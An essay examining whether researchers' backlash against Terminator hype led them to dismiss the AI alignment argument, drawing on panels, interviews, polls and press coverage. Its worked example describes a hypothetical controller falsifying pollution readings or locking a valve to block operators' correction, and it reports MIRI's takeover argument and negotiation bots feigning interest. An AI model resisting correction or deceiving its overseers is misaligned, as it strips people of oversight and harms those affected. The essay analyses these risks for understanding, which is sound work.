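# How Opposing Science Fiction Hype Shaped AI Researchers' Views of AI Risk

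## Background: the alignment argument, the film scenario and the claim to be tested

The phrase "AI risk" covers at least two concerns. In the film scenario, which most people know from *The Terminator* (1984), machines become conscious, turn hostile and attack people. According to the alignment argument, a capable AI system with a badly specified goal can do great harm while pursuing it, even without malice, consciousness or a robot body. Alignment here means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want.

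In the 2010s many AI researchers tried to correct press stories about killer robots and machines waking up. Some writers believe this effort did harm by leading researchers to dismiss the alignment argument along with the stories. David Krueger (2023) gave one version of this claim in *Facing AI extinction*. The claim is about why researchers dismissed the argument. Whether the argument is correct is a separate question, since people can dismiss both sound and unsound arguments for bad reasons.

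### Russell's version of the argument

In November 2014 the website Edge.org, which publishes exchanges among scientists, ran *The Myth of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had recently warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had just published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Lanier thought the whole conversation was misguided. He described the fear of a machine takeover as a version of the Frankenstein myth, a religious story applied to a technical field.

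Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the main AI textbook, was among those who replied. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) agreed that there had been many unconvincing arguments about AI, including ones in which consciousness and evil intent spontaneously emerge. His own concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". The research group AI Impacts later put this wording to AI researchers in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

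Russell defined the quality of a decision as its expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the expected utility of an action is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The designer presumably chooses the scores, and Russell's first point is that these may not match what people care about, because human values are very hard to pin down. His second point is that any sufficiently capable system will act to keep itself running and to acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". Aims like these, which are useful for almost any goal, are called instrumental subgoals.

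Russell added that a system optimising over n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. He compared the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* traces the same warning about the gap between a stated wish and the intended one through the golem of Prague and the sorcerer's apprentice.

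### A worked example

Suppose a controller runs a power plant. It can set the fuel rate f anywhere from 0 to 100, and its goal is to maximise output, which equals 10f. Burning fuel also causes pollution, whose harm to people equals 0.1f², but the designers left pollution out of the goal.

The controller sets f to 100. Output is then worth 1,000 and pollution costs 1,000, so the net value to people is 0. The best rate for people maximises 10f − 0.1f². The slope of that curve, 10 − 0.2f, is zero at f = 50, where output is worth 500 and pollution costs 250, leaving a net value of 250.

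This is close to the simplest example of Russell's remark about n and k. People care about two quantities, but the controller's goal includes only one. Pollution, the one left out, still reaches its maximum because the same fuel drives both.

The word "often" in the remark matters because an omission is not always harmful. If pollution had cost only 0.01f², people's curve would still have been rising at f = 100, and they would have made the same choice as the controller. A missing term matters only when what was left out conflicts strongly enough with what was asked for. In that case, more power makes matters worse. If the original controller had the same goal but a bigger furnace, so that f could reach 200, it would choose 200. Output would be 2,000 and pollution would cost 4,000, leaving people 2,000 worse off than with no plant.

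So far the operators can put things right by turning the fuel down. If the plant runs for ten hours, and they notice the smoke after the first hour and cut f to 50 for the other nine, total output is 1,000 + 9 × 500 = 5,500. If nobody interferes, it is 10,000. A controller that could predict the operators' reaction and prevent it, for example by falsifying the pollution readings or locking the valve, would score 4,500 more by doing so. People would lose the full 2,250 that the correction was worth to them. Nobody gave this controller the goal of staying in charge, but doing so helps it maximise output.

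A real plant controller can do none of this. It has no model of its operators and no action that would stop them, which is why the argument concerns much more capable systems. The example also shows why the argument depends on both of Russell's points. A badly chosen goal alone produces a faulty machine, which engineers deal with all the time. Resistance to correction could turn that fault into an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

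### Why consciousness and hostility are not required

The calculation uses a set of available actions, a prediction of what each would lead to, and a score. Nothing in the example is conscious, hostile or a robot, and f = 100 would still get the top score if the controller had feelings.

In the same Edge exchange, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters. He thought that people who feared this were projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that it had never worried about machines being megalomaniacs. It argued that a machine whose only goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would do best by turning all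 available resources into computing hardware and getting rid of anyone who might interfere. Russell made the same argument about self-preservation five years later. Death is not bad in itself for a machine, he wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, but a machine can hardly achieve its objectives if it is dead.

MIRI went as far as to say that taking over the world is a good idea for almost any goal a superhuman AI could have. This is most plausible for goals without an upper limit. A plant controller told to produce 500 units an hour and no more would set f = 50 and satisfy everyone. (MIRI knew of this objection and referred readers to Bostrom's book for an answer.) But someone then has to know that 500 is the right limit, which brings back the difficulty of specifying goals.

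Anyone who rejects the alignment argument on its merits has to deny at least one of its premises. They might deny that designers will leave out something important, that a system could become able to resist correction, or that people would fail to catch the fault in time. Denying that machines will become conscious does not refute the argument, because the argument doesn't assume they will.

### What belongs to the film scenario

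In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware. When its operators try to shut it down, it starts a nuclear war and builds humanoid machines to hunt the survivors. The alignment argument shares only some of this story's features.

| Feature of the film scenario | Does the alignment argument need it? |
|---|---|
| The machine becomes conscious | No |
| It feels hatred or fear towards people | No |
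| It rebels against the goal its makers gave it | No. The harm comes from pursuing that goal |
| It has a robot body | No, but it needs some way to affect the world |
| It is extremely capable | Yes, at least capable enough to foresee and obstruct correction |
| It resists being switched off | Yes, for lasting harm, as an instrumental subgoal |

On the robot body, Lanier argued that the danger lies in the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. He imagined cheap flying drones that kill people, and said it would make no difference whether terrorists or an AI system sent them. He thought talk of AI distracts from the political problem of controlling such devices. In the plant, the actuator is the fuel valve, and a valve that cannot open past 50 gives people the 250 they want. Lanier's remedy works there because someone knows where to put the stop and the controller has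 no other way to raise output. MIRI thought Lanier had the emphasis backwards, because humans rule the planet through their intelligence rather than their actuators.

The two stories overlap in the last two rows of the table, so much that some writers see no real gap between them. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, Matthew Yglesias argued that the first two films are about the alignment problem, and noted that people who worry about it seem to dislike the comparison. Skynet fights back when people try to shut it down. Other films come even closer to the alignment argument. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* contrasts Skynet with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills the crew by following its mission logic.

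A researcher who mentions *The Terminator* while dismissing AI risk has not necessarily confused the film scenario with the alignment argument. The test is whether the researcher addresses only consciousness, hatred and robots, or also the claims on which the alignment argument depends.

### The claim in four steps

The causal claim joins four separate statements:

1. The press presented AI risk as the film scenario.
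2. Researchers set out to correct that picture.
3. Their corrections treated the alignment argument as the same thing.
4. This became a norm in the field, and the norm discouraged work on the alignment argument and discussion of it.

There is some evidence for each of the first three steps. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* reached cinemas in 2019, BBC News's *Why Terminator: Dark Fate is sending a shudder through AI labs* noted that outlets had repeatedly used stills from the films to illustrate stories about fairly small advances. As early as November 2014, *Is AI a Myth*, an essay on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, counted Lanier among several prominent thinkers who had challenged a "flawed narrative" about AI within a few months. These thinkers had a practical motive as well as an intellectual one. Lanier complained that hype, meaning exaggerated claims about what AI can do or soon will do, leads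 to AI winters, periods when the promises fail and funding and interest collapse. On the third step, Russell observed that many contributors to the Edge exchange seemed to be answering the weak arguments and ignoring the more substantial ones.

That is only one exchange on one website, and several participants, including Pinker, were not AI researchers. One step of the claim could also be true without the next. The press may have featured many robots and researchers may have objected, but their objections may have had little to do with what they thought about misspecified goals. Or researchers may have treated the two concerns as one in public without creating a norm.

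### Rival explanations

Other causes could have produced the same dismissal. Researchers may have thought that the relevant kind of AI was too far off to worry about, or that other harms were more urgent and talk of extinction distracted from them. Their careers and funding may have been at stake, especially in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). Deep learning had only begun to dominate the field around 2012, and Krueger recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that its leaders were just starting to see their work succeed. Researchers may also have considered the argument and rejected it.

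Russell himself suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against what looked like an attack. This explanation falls somewhere between the causal claim and the explanation based on careers. A researcher could defend the field in this way without having confused the alignment argument with the film scenario.

Timing is one way to tell these explanations apart. If researchers were dismissing the alignment argument before the headlines of 2014, those headlines cannot have started the habit, though they may have reinforced it.

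The content of researchers' rebuttals provides another test. People who have considered the alignment argument and rejected it should be able to say which part is false. People who have confused it with the film scenario will talk about consciousness and evil robots, and should become more sympathetic when they hear the argument without the film scenario. Those who think the problem is remote or less urgent than other problems may accept the whole argument and still decline to work on it.

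If a norm kept researchers quiet, they should sound more worried in private than in public, but the career explanation predicts the same gap. Krueger has told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the subject was taboo and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it, which fits both explanations. This fear would support the causal claim if researchers were afraid of looking like someone who believes in *The Terminator*, but they could have been afraid of scaring off funders even if the film had never been made.

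The years after 2022 are perhaps the best test, because AI systems became much more capable while hype about them grew. Researchers who doubted the risk mainly because they thought dangerous AI was far off should have become more worried as it got closer. Those who were mainly reacting against hype should have held to their doubts more firmly as the hype grew.

The same person often gave more than one reason. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC in 2019 that the *Terminator* films don't match how researchers build AI systems. In the same interview, Futurism reported, he said, "We are very far from super-intelligent AI systems." The interview doesn't show whether his objection to the films or his forecast mattered more to him.

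## What researchers thought before the headlines of 2014

The press stories usually blamed for researchers' dismissal of AI risk appeared in 2014 or later. Evidence about AI researchers' views before then comes mainly from a 2008–09 panel, a series of written interviews that began in 2011 and a 2012–13 poll. By that time the field also had long experience of hype, most of it unrelated to killer robots.

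### What the AI winters taught

AI began with large promises. In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute test (American Heritage). The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) notes that promises of human-level AI within a few decades soon followed.

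In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council and judged that it had fallen far short of expectations. Britain then stopped funding AI at most of its universities. DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded much of the work, cut its support at around the same time. Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. *Machinery of the Mind* describes an exhibition hall where one company announced in its brochure "We've built a better brain" and pointed out that expert systems don't get sick or resign. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", sat there looking unimpressed. Within a few years the market for specialised AI computers had collapsed and DARPA had cut its funding again.

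John Markoff reported in the New York Times in October 2005 that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like dreamers. The mood was improving by then, because a robot car called Stanley had just driven itself across a desert. Usher (2005) quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec as saying that "decades of disappointing experimental results" had led many informed observers to expect no solution for decades more, and that everyone now knew differently. But four years later, MIT News (2009) wrote that, to many researchers, AI seemed to have spent much of its history "wandering in the wilderness".

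Forecasts from the period were correspondingly cautious. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, the organisers asked how soon machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 respondents, 50 said more than 50 years and another 50 said never. The organisers did not publish these results, but Müller and Bostrom later obtained them.

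This history makes it hard to tell whether researchers dismissed AI risk because they thought dangerous AI was very far off or because they were reacting to hype. They may have thought it was far off because so many earlier predictions had failed, which would make their forecast partly a reaction to hype. But this hype was hopeful, and much of it came from the field and the companies selling its products, so researchers could have learned from it without seeing films like *The Terminator*.

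Doubts about a machine takeover are older than that film too. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Among those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". So just before the first AI winter, a large minority of the field, perhaps even half, took the risk seriously.

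### The Asilomar panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who became prominent public critics of concerns about AI risk in the following decade. The AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

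After months of discussion by email, the panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The chairs chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, though they thought the comparison had limits. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that the biologists had faced a fast-moving technology and a recent moratorium on research, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

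One of the panel's three subgroups considered long-term outcomes, including an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about this, about a "coming singularity" (the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term for the radical change he expected to follow) and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup suggested outreach to explain how unlikely such outcomes were and to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

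The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, wrote that people worried about the "rise of intelligent machines" and that popular novels and films about robots escaping control fuelled the worry. They also mentioned a sense of urgency among non-experts, citing Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it as the example. The interim report doesn't discuss misspecified goals or the argument for instrumental subgoals that the researcher Steve Omohundro had published in 2008. Horvitz and Selman wanted to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" with the public, but they didn't explain it in the report.

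This looks much like the second and third steps of the causal claim, five years early. Leading researchers set out to correct a picture they associated with fiction, which included loss of control. But the case fits only partly, because the panel also agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, "to minimize unexpected outcomes", and some members wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was. People trying to make the subject off limits would be unlikely to recommend such research. Members presented highlights at the field's main international conference that July, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

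In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist and "perhaps 'over-hyped'". He remembered a general feeling that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. Researchers were therefore already thinking about hype, but also about the slow pace of their work.

### Kruel's interviews

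Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the community blog LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed researchers a list of questions about AI risk and posted their replies (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people who answered. Most worked in AI or close to it, but the group included the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

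Kruel first asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly human-level AI. He then asked how likely it was that "badly done AI", by which he meant a general AI that could modify itself and was not provably non-dangerous, would cause human extinction. He also asked whether such a system could become massively superhuman within hours, days or five years, whether it was important to make AI "provably friendly" before building it, and how the risk compared with other existential risks. He reworded several of these questions during the series.

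Researchers' predictions varied widely. Richard Loosemore predicted an even chance of human-level AI by 2020, Nils Nilsson by 2050, Michael Littman by 2062 and Kevin Korb by 2200. The estimates of the chance of extinction varied even more.

| Respondent | Chance of extinction from badly done AI | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Monica Anderson | 0.00% | People can always unplug a fallible machine |
| Michael Littman | "epsilon", or close to zero | If society collapses, human stupidity will be the cause |
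| Nils Nilsson | 0.01% this century | "Beyond that, who knows?" |
| Peter Gacs | Near 1% | Machines would have no need to eradicate humans |
| Donald Loveland | 95% ultimately | Artificial minds will replace humans by a kind of evolution, but not this century |

Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind a year before, was among the most worried. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* (2017) quotes him as saying that human extinction would probably occur eventually and that technology would likely play a part. He was much less sure that extinction would come soon after human-level AI, and guessed the chance was between 5% and 50%. He ranked AI as the century's top risk.

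The most common reason for not worrying was that advanced AI seemed far off. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, David Plaisted said he had long wondered about such questions and was surprised that people weren't more concerned, but he wasn't worried because the problems of AI seemed so difficult. Korb called safety "the key issue in the ethics of AI" but added that no project was near success. In Kruel's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber, a deep learning pioneer, put the chance of AI wiping people out as "low for the next few months", though he thought rapid self-improvement was quite likely within decades. He said some of his colleagues were interested in the risk, "but most don't think it's relevant right now".

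Others disputed particular premises. Littman doubted that a machine could raise its intelligence by introspection, because it would still have to experiment in the world to learn what works. Peter Bentley thought intelligent computers would be friendly, because they would be very stupid to get in the way of a species as deadly as humans. The power-plant controller that locks its valve is a counterexample, but Bentley was at least addressing what a capable machine would do.

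Of 21 respondents, at least seven mentioned films, fictional characters or science fiction, and one, Bentley, mentioned consciousness. He thought it extremely unlikely that an AI would become "self aware" and take over the world as in the movies, and considered a pot plant a better candidate. Gacs dismissed the question about rapid self-improvement as presupposing a science-fiction scenario. Leo Pape thought people overestimated the risks, partly because of films and partly because scientists oversold their work. But Michael Dyer and Eray Ozkural mentioned fiction while warning of danger. Dyer thought Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics were too weak to protect anyone.

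Littman's complaint fits the causal claim best. His group showed its learning algorithms on robots because the public found robots easier to follow than equations. He wrote in Kruel's *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* that after every demonstration somebody asked whether this was the first step toward Skynet, a question that "stops all useful and interesting discussion about the research". He concluded that people were "hypersensitive" to AI risk. In 2017, after three years of headlines, he still thought human-level AI was very far off, according to jefftk's *Conversation with Michael Littman*.

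William Uther wrote in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* that the likely problems were "less 'Terminator' and more 'Sorcerer's apprentice'". This is almost exactly the distinction between the film scenario and the alignment argument. Yet he found such problems less worrying because the AI generally wouldn't be trying to hurt anyone. He had set aside the film scenario but kept its assumption that serious danger requires malice.

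The interviews are a weak guide to what the whole field believed. Kruel reported that most of the experts he wrote to hadn't responded, and that some who did asked him not to publish their answers. His questions never explained how a machine might become dangerous. Several people objected to the word "provably" and said little about the danger; Pape remarked that proof is for mathematics, not actual machines. Readers of the series complained that the wording invited dismissal. Nilsson was an exception, since he pointed Kruel to an article by Omohundro before answering. He put the risk at 0.01% this century, but wanted safety spending to start slightly above its current level and grow greatly as general AI came closer.

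### The Müller and Bostrom poll

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups a more standard set of questions. To avoid words that might associate the poll with a particular camp, they used the term "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents to assume that such a machine would eventually exist, and to divide 100% among five possible long-term effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

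| Group | Replies | On balance bad (mean) | Extremely bad (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 17% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 12% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 13% | 8% |
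| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 13% | 18% |

The overall 18% is weak evidence of what mainstream AI researchers thought. Two thirds of the replies came from the first two groups, whose members had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The average for the Greek association and the most-cited authors, weighted by number of replies, is about 7%.

Even 7% is a high probability for an existential catastrophe, and it is hard to reconcile with a field that regarded the idea as absurd. But these figures are means, and a few very worried respondents can pull a mean up to that level. If three of the 29 most-cited authors had answered 77% and the other 26 had answered zero, the group's mean would have been 8%.

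People who thought the subject silly may also have deleted the emailed questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that it was biased and showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more answers, too few to show whether skeptics had been less likely to reply. Among the most-cited authors who did reply, the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2050, so many of them could put the risk well above zero and still see it as a problem for later.

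### What the earlier evidence does to the causal claim

The headlines of 2014 cannot have created doubts that Horvitz and Selman reported in 2009. It is harder to rule out that earlier hype shaped researchers' views. Films about hostile machines had been around for decades, Kurzweil's predictions were selling well, and the panel, in responding to both, already treated loss of control as a popular fear that experts should calm. Littman's Skynet questions show how this could irritate a researcher. Such irritation quite possibly made some researchers less curious about the alignment argument when they encountered it.

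Still, most of Kruel's respondents mainly cited how far off human-level AI was, rather than irritation. The AI winters, not Hollywood, had given them reason to think so. Selman's slides also suggest that technical progress shaped researchers' views. About five years after the panel, he saw a change in sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. If he was right, progress was making some researchers take the subject more seriously around the time the headlines were supposedly leading them to dismiss it.

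The headlines could still have hardened other researchers' doubts or changed how they voiced them. Before 2014, a sceptical researcher might explain his views to a professional panel or in reply to a stranger's email. Afterwards, he was more likely to be talking to a reporter whose readers had just heard Hawking's warning.

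## What the press printed, and what researchers thought it printed

Hawking's first widely read warning about AI was an article he wrote with Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published in the Huffington Post on 19 April 2014. The occasion was *Transcendence*, a film released that month in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind lives on in a computer. The Independent ran a version of the article on 1 May.

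### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction" might be the worst mistake in history, though they granted that the film made it tempting. They imagined technology that could outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people can't understand. They didn't describe a robot army or a machine that becomes conscious and hates its makers.

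The article doesn't contain the alignment argument either. The four scientists warned that people might be unable to control such a machine, but didn't explain why a machine without malice would do harm. A reporter who wanted to explain the danger had to find a reason elsewhere, and the article's first sentence mentioned a Hollywood film they could use. The Independent put only Hawking's name in its headline and his photograph at the top, although Russell was the only computer scientist among the four.

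Within days, on 22 April, the blogger Eugene Wei quoted the article at length under the heading *We should take Skynet seriously*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had a similar reception that summer. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a post on the community site MetaFilter, recommended the book for its "detailed arguments in support of your fears of Skynet". The post also linked to an extract in Slate, headlined "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines". The extract was about how a machine's intelligence relates to its goals, which is close to the centre of the alignment argument.

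Musk was less careful than the scientists. In June 2014 he told CNBC that there had been films about this sort of thing, "like Terminator". In August he tweeted that people should read Bostrom's book and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At an MIT symposium in October he said AI was probably the biggest existential threat, and added that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He compared its developers to the man in the story who is sure his pentagram and holy water will control the demon.

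Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The sentence was reported around the world, and Edge's *Will artificial intelligence spell the end of humanity?* (2016) repeats it. Hawking found the primitive AI of the time useful, but he feared a machine that could redesign itself faster and faster while slow biological evolution held humans back.

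Other outlets picked up such remarks. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* covered the *Transcendence* article. Truthdig's *Will the Machines Ever Rise Up?* relayed a 2015 Guardian feature that cited Musk's remark about existential threats.

| Original words | Headline | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking and colleagues: AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all" | TechRadar: "Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control" | Cortana, an AI character from the *Halo* video games |
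| Musk: AI is probably "our biggest existential threat" | Truthdig: "Will the Machines Ever Rise Up?" | A still from *Terminator 3* |

The scientists had mentioned Siri only as an early symptom of a technological race whose later achievements would dwarf it. TechRadar's headline put Siri in charge of the future, which made the warning sound silly. Truthdig made a more serious change by asking whether machines would "willfully turn on their human creators". A reader who thought this absurd would have felt entitled to dismiss Musk's remark as well. But Musk was partly responsible, since he had brought up both the Terminator and the demon himself.

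In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Many leading AI researchers signed it. CNET's headline was "Artificial intelligence experts sign open letter to protect mankind from machines", and the BBC's was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research". The BBC's headline almost reversed the message, since the signatories wanted more research of this kind and had not promised to do less of any other.

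Some journalists were fed up too. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* described recycled quotations from Musk and Hawking as "a goldmine for harried reporters and editors", who needed only to paste them in and add a headline evoking skeletal androids.

The first step of the causal claim, that the press presented AI risk as the film scenario, therefore holds for much of the coverage in these months. But many of the film references came from people who were worried about AI. Musk, Wei and the MetaFilter post all used the film to support their warnings. A researcher annoyed by *Terminator* comparisons could reasonably have blamed the people giving the warnings as well as the people reporting them.

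### The chatbots that "invented a language"

The best-known case of bad reporting came in 2017. That June, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about teaching chatbots to bargain. Two negotiators see the same few books, hats and balls, and have to divide them up by exchanging messages in English. Each has private values for the objects, which add up to ten points. With one hat and five other objects, one negotiator might value the hat at five points and everything else at one point each, while the other values the hat at zero. If they fail to agree, both score zero.

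The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily. They then had copies of the model bargain with each other and adjusted them to win more points. When both copies learned at once, their messages drifted from English. In one exchange, a bot began a remark about the balls and then repeated "to me" over and over.

The score counted only points, so neither bot lost anything by writing gibberish that the other could use. But the researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they froze one copy and let only the other learn. The learner then had to deal with a partner that still wrote more or less as people do. Lewis and colleagues covered this problem in about a sentence of the paper. They put more emphasis on another result, that the bots sometimes feigned interest in an object that was worthless to them so that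 they could give it up later as a concession, though nobody had programmed them to do this.

On 14 July the magazine Fast Company ran a story headed "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" It quoted the researchers and explained that the bots had not been rewarded for using English. By the end of the month other outlets were presenting the change of settings as an emergency. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and the Independent ran a similar one. The Daily Mirror quoted an expert's warning that robot intelligence is dangerous. On 1 August BBC News told readers that there was probably no need to panic, and noted that the Sun had added pictures of scary-looking androids.

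The researchers had dealt with the drift before they published the paper, about six weeks before the headlines. No robots were involved, and no one had pulled a plug in alarm. Dhruv Batra, a co-author, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a Facebook post. He pointed out that researchers had for decades studied agents that develop their own codes, and that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as shutting down an AI. Otherwise, he wrote, every AI researcher would be pulling the plug whenever they stopped a job on a computer.

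Batra also explained that agents trying to solve a task will often find unintuitive ways to maximise their reward, which is the first half of the alignment argument. The designers cared about points and readable English, but the score included only points, much as the power-plant controller's goal included output but not pollution. The second half of the argument was missing, because the bots could not notice the researchers' correction, let alone resist it. The newspapers had presented a small, harmless case of a badly specified goal as the film scenario.

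Batra's correction shows that a researcher could be furious about killer-robot stories and still describe the underlying problem accurately. It also shows how ordinary the problem looked inside a laboratory, where Batra treated it as a familiar nuisance of training, fixed it and moved on. Even without press coverage, someone who sees such faults every week may find it harder to believe that one of them could threaten humanity.

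### Lipton's complaint

In March 2017, four months before the chatbot headlines, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton published a blog post called *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*. By 2018 he was an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Nieman Lab recalls that he described coverage of AI as "sensationalized crap". He told the Guardian that year that people were afraid of the wrong things, and that policymakers were holding earnest meetings about the rights of robots when they should have been discussing discrimination by algorithms.

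Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, reports that many computer scientists and technologists in private companies make the same complaint in conversation. Several called the coverage relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". This is a claim about most of the coverage, which goes further than saying the press gets things wrong, and a researcher can check it by counting articles.

Interviews suggest that the belief that coverage was sensational was common in universities too. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* (Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick, 2020) reports on interviews held in 2019 with 18 British and Canadian academics who used AI to study public health. The interviews were supposed to be about ethics, but nine of the ten British researchers and four of the eight Canadians talked about how public portrayals exaggerated the technology.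 One said that reporters treated AI as though "it's from the films rather than what it actually is".

Samuel and her colleagues then looked at 90 newspaper articles about AI in health and classed 78 as positive. The researchers were right that the press exaggerated, and some had complained about excessive enthusiasm as well as excessive fear. But in their own field, the exaggeration was overwhelmingly hopeful. The robots they remembered from the news must have come from somewhere else, or from a few memorable stories.

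For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from computing, the social sciences and the humanities in the summer of 2020. When asked which stories about AI dominate, the scholars mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL in *2001*. One scientist found the stories of job losses and human doom "very annoying if you work in the field" because, in the scientist's view, they were broadly untrue. Almost all the participants thought superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality. Chubb and colleagues noted that they had studied these scholars' beliefs about the stories in circulation and hadn't checked which stories actually circulate.

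### Counting the articles

In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal (2020) examined the belief that negative news coverage, particularly the use of *Terminator* images, is to blame for public fear of AI. They called this belief the "Terminator Syndrome". The name is also a pun. The belief can terminate a conversation between scientists and the public before it starts, because a scientist who expects hostility from journalists may not talk to them.

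Garvey and Maskal analyzed news coverage of AI from 1956 to 2018 with Google's Cloud Natural Language tool. The tool gives a text a score between −1 and +1 for how negative or positive its language is, and a magnitude for how much emotion of either kind it contains. If coverage was mostly negative, as researchers believed, the scores should have leaned negative. Garvey and Maskal concluded that the evidence did not support this belief.

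This counts against the complaint that coverage is relentlessly negative. It is weaker evidence about the use of *The Terminator*, because the tool scores only words and would rate a cheerful article the same with or without a picture of a metal skull above it. The tool also measures the tone of the language, which can differ from the outlook for AI. An article about a program that catches deadly cancers early will mention disease and death often, though the news is good. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, had noted this problem and used human readers instead.

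Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel, and Ethan Fast searched more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three online workers to rate each one from pessimistic to optimistic and mark any specific hopes or fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. So a different method, applied to one newspaper, also showed mostly favourable coverage.

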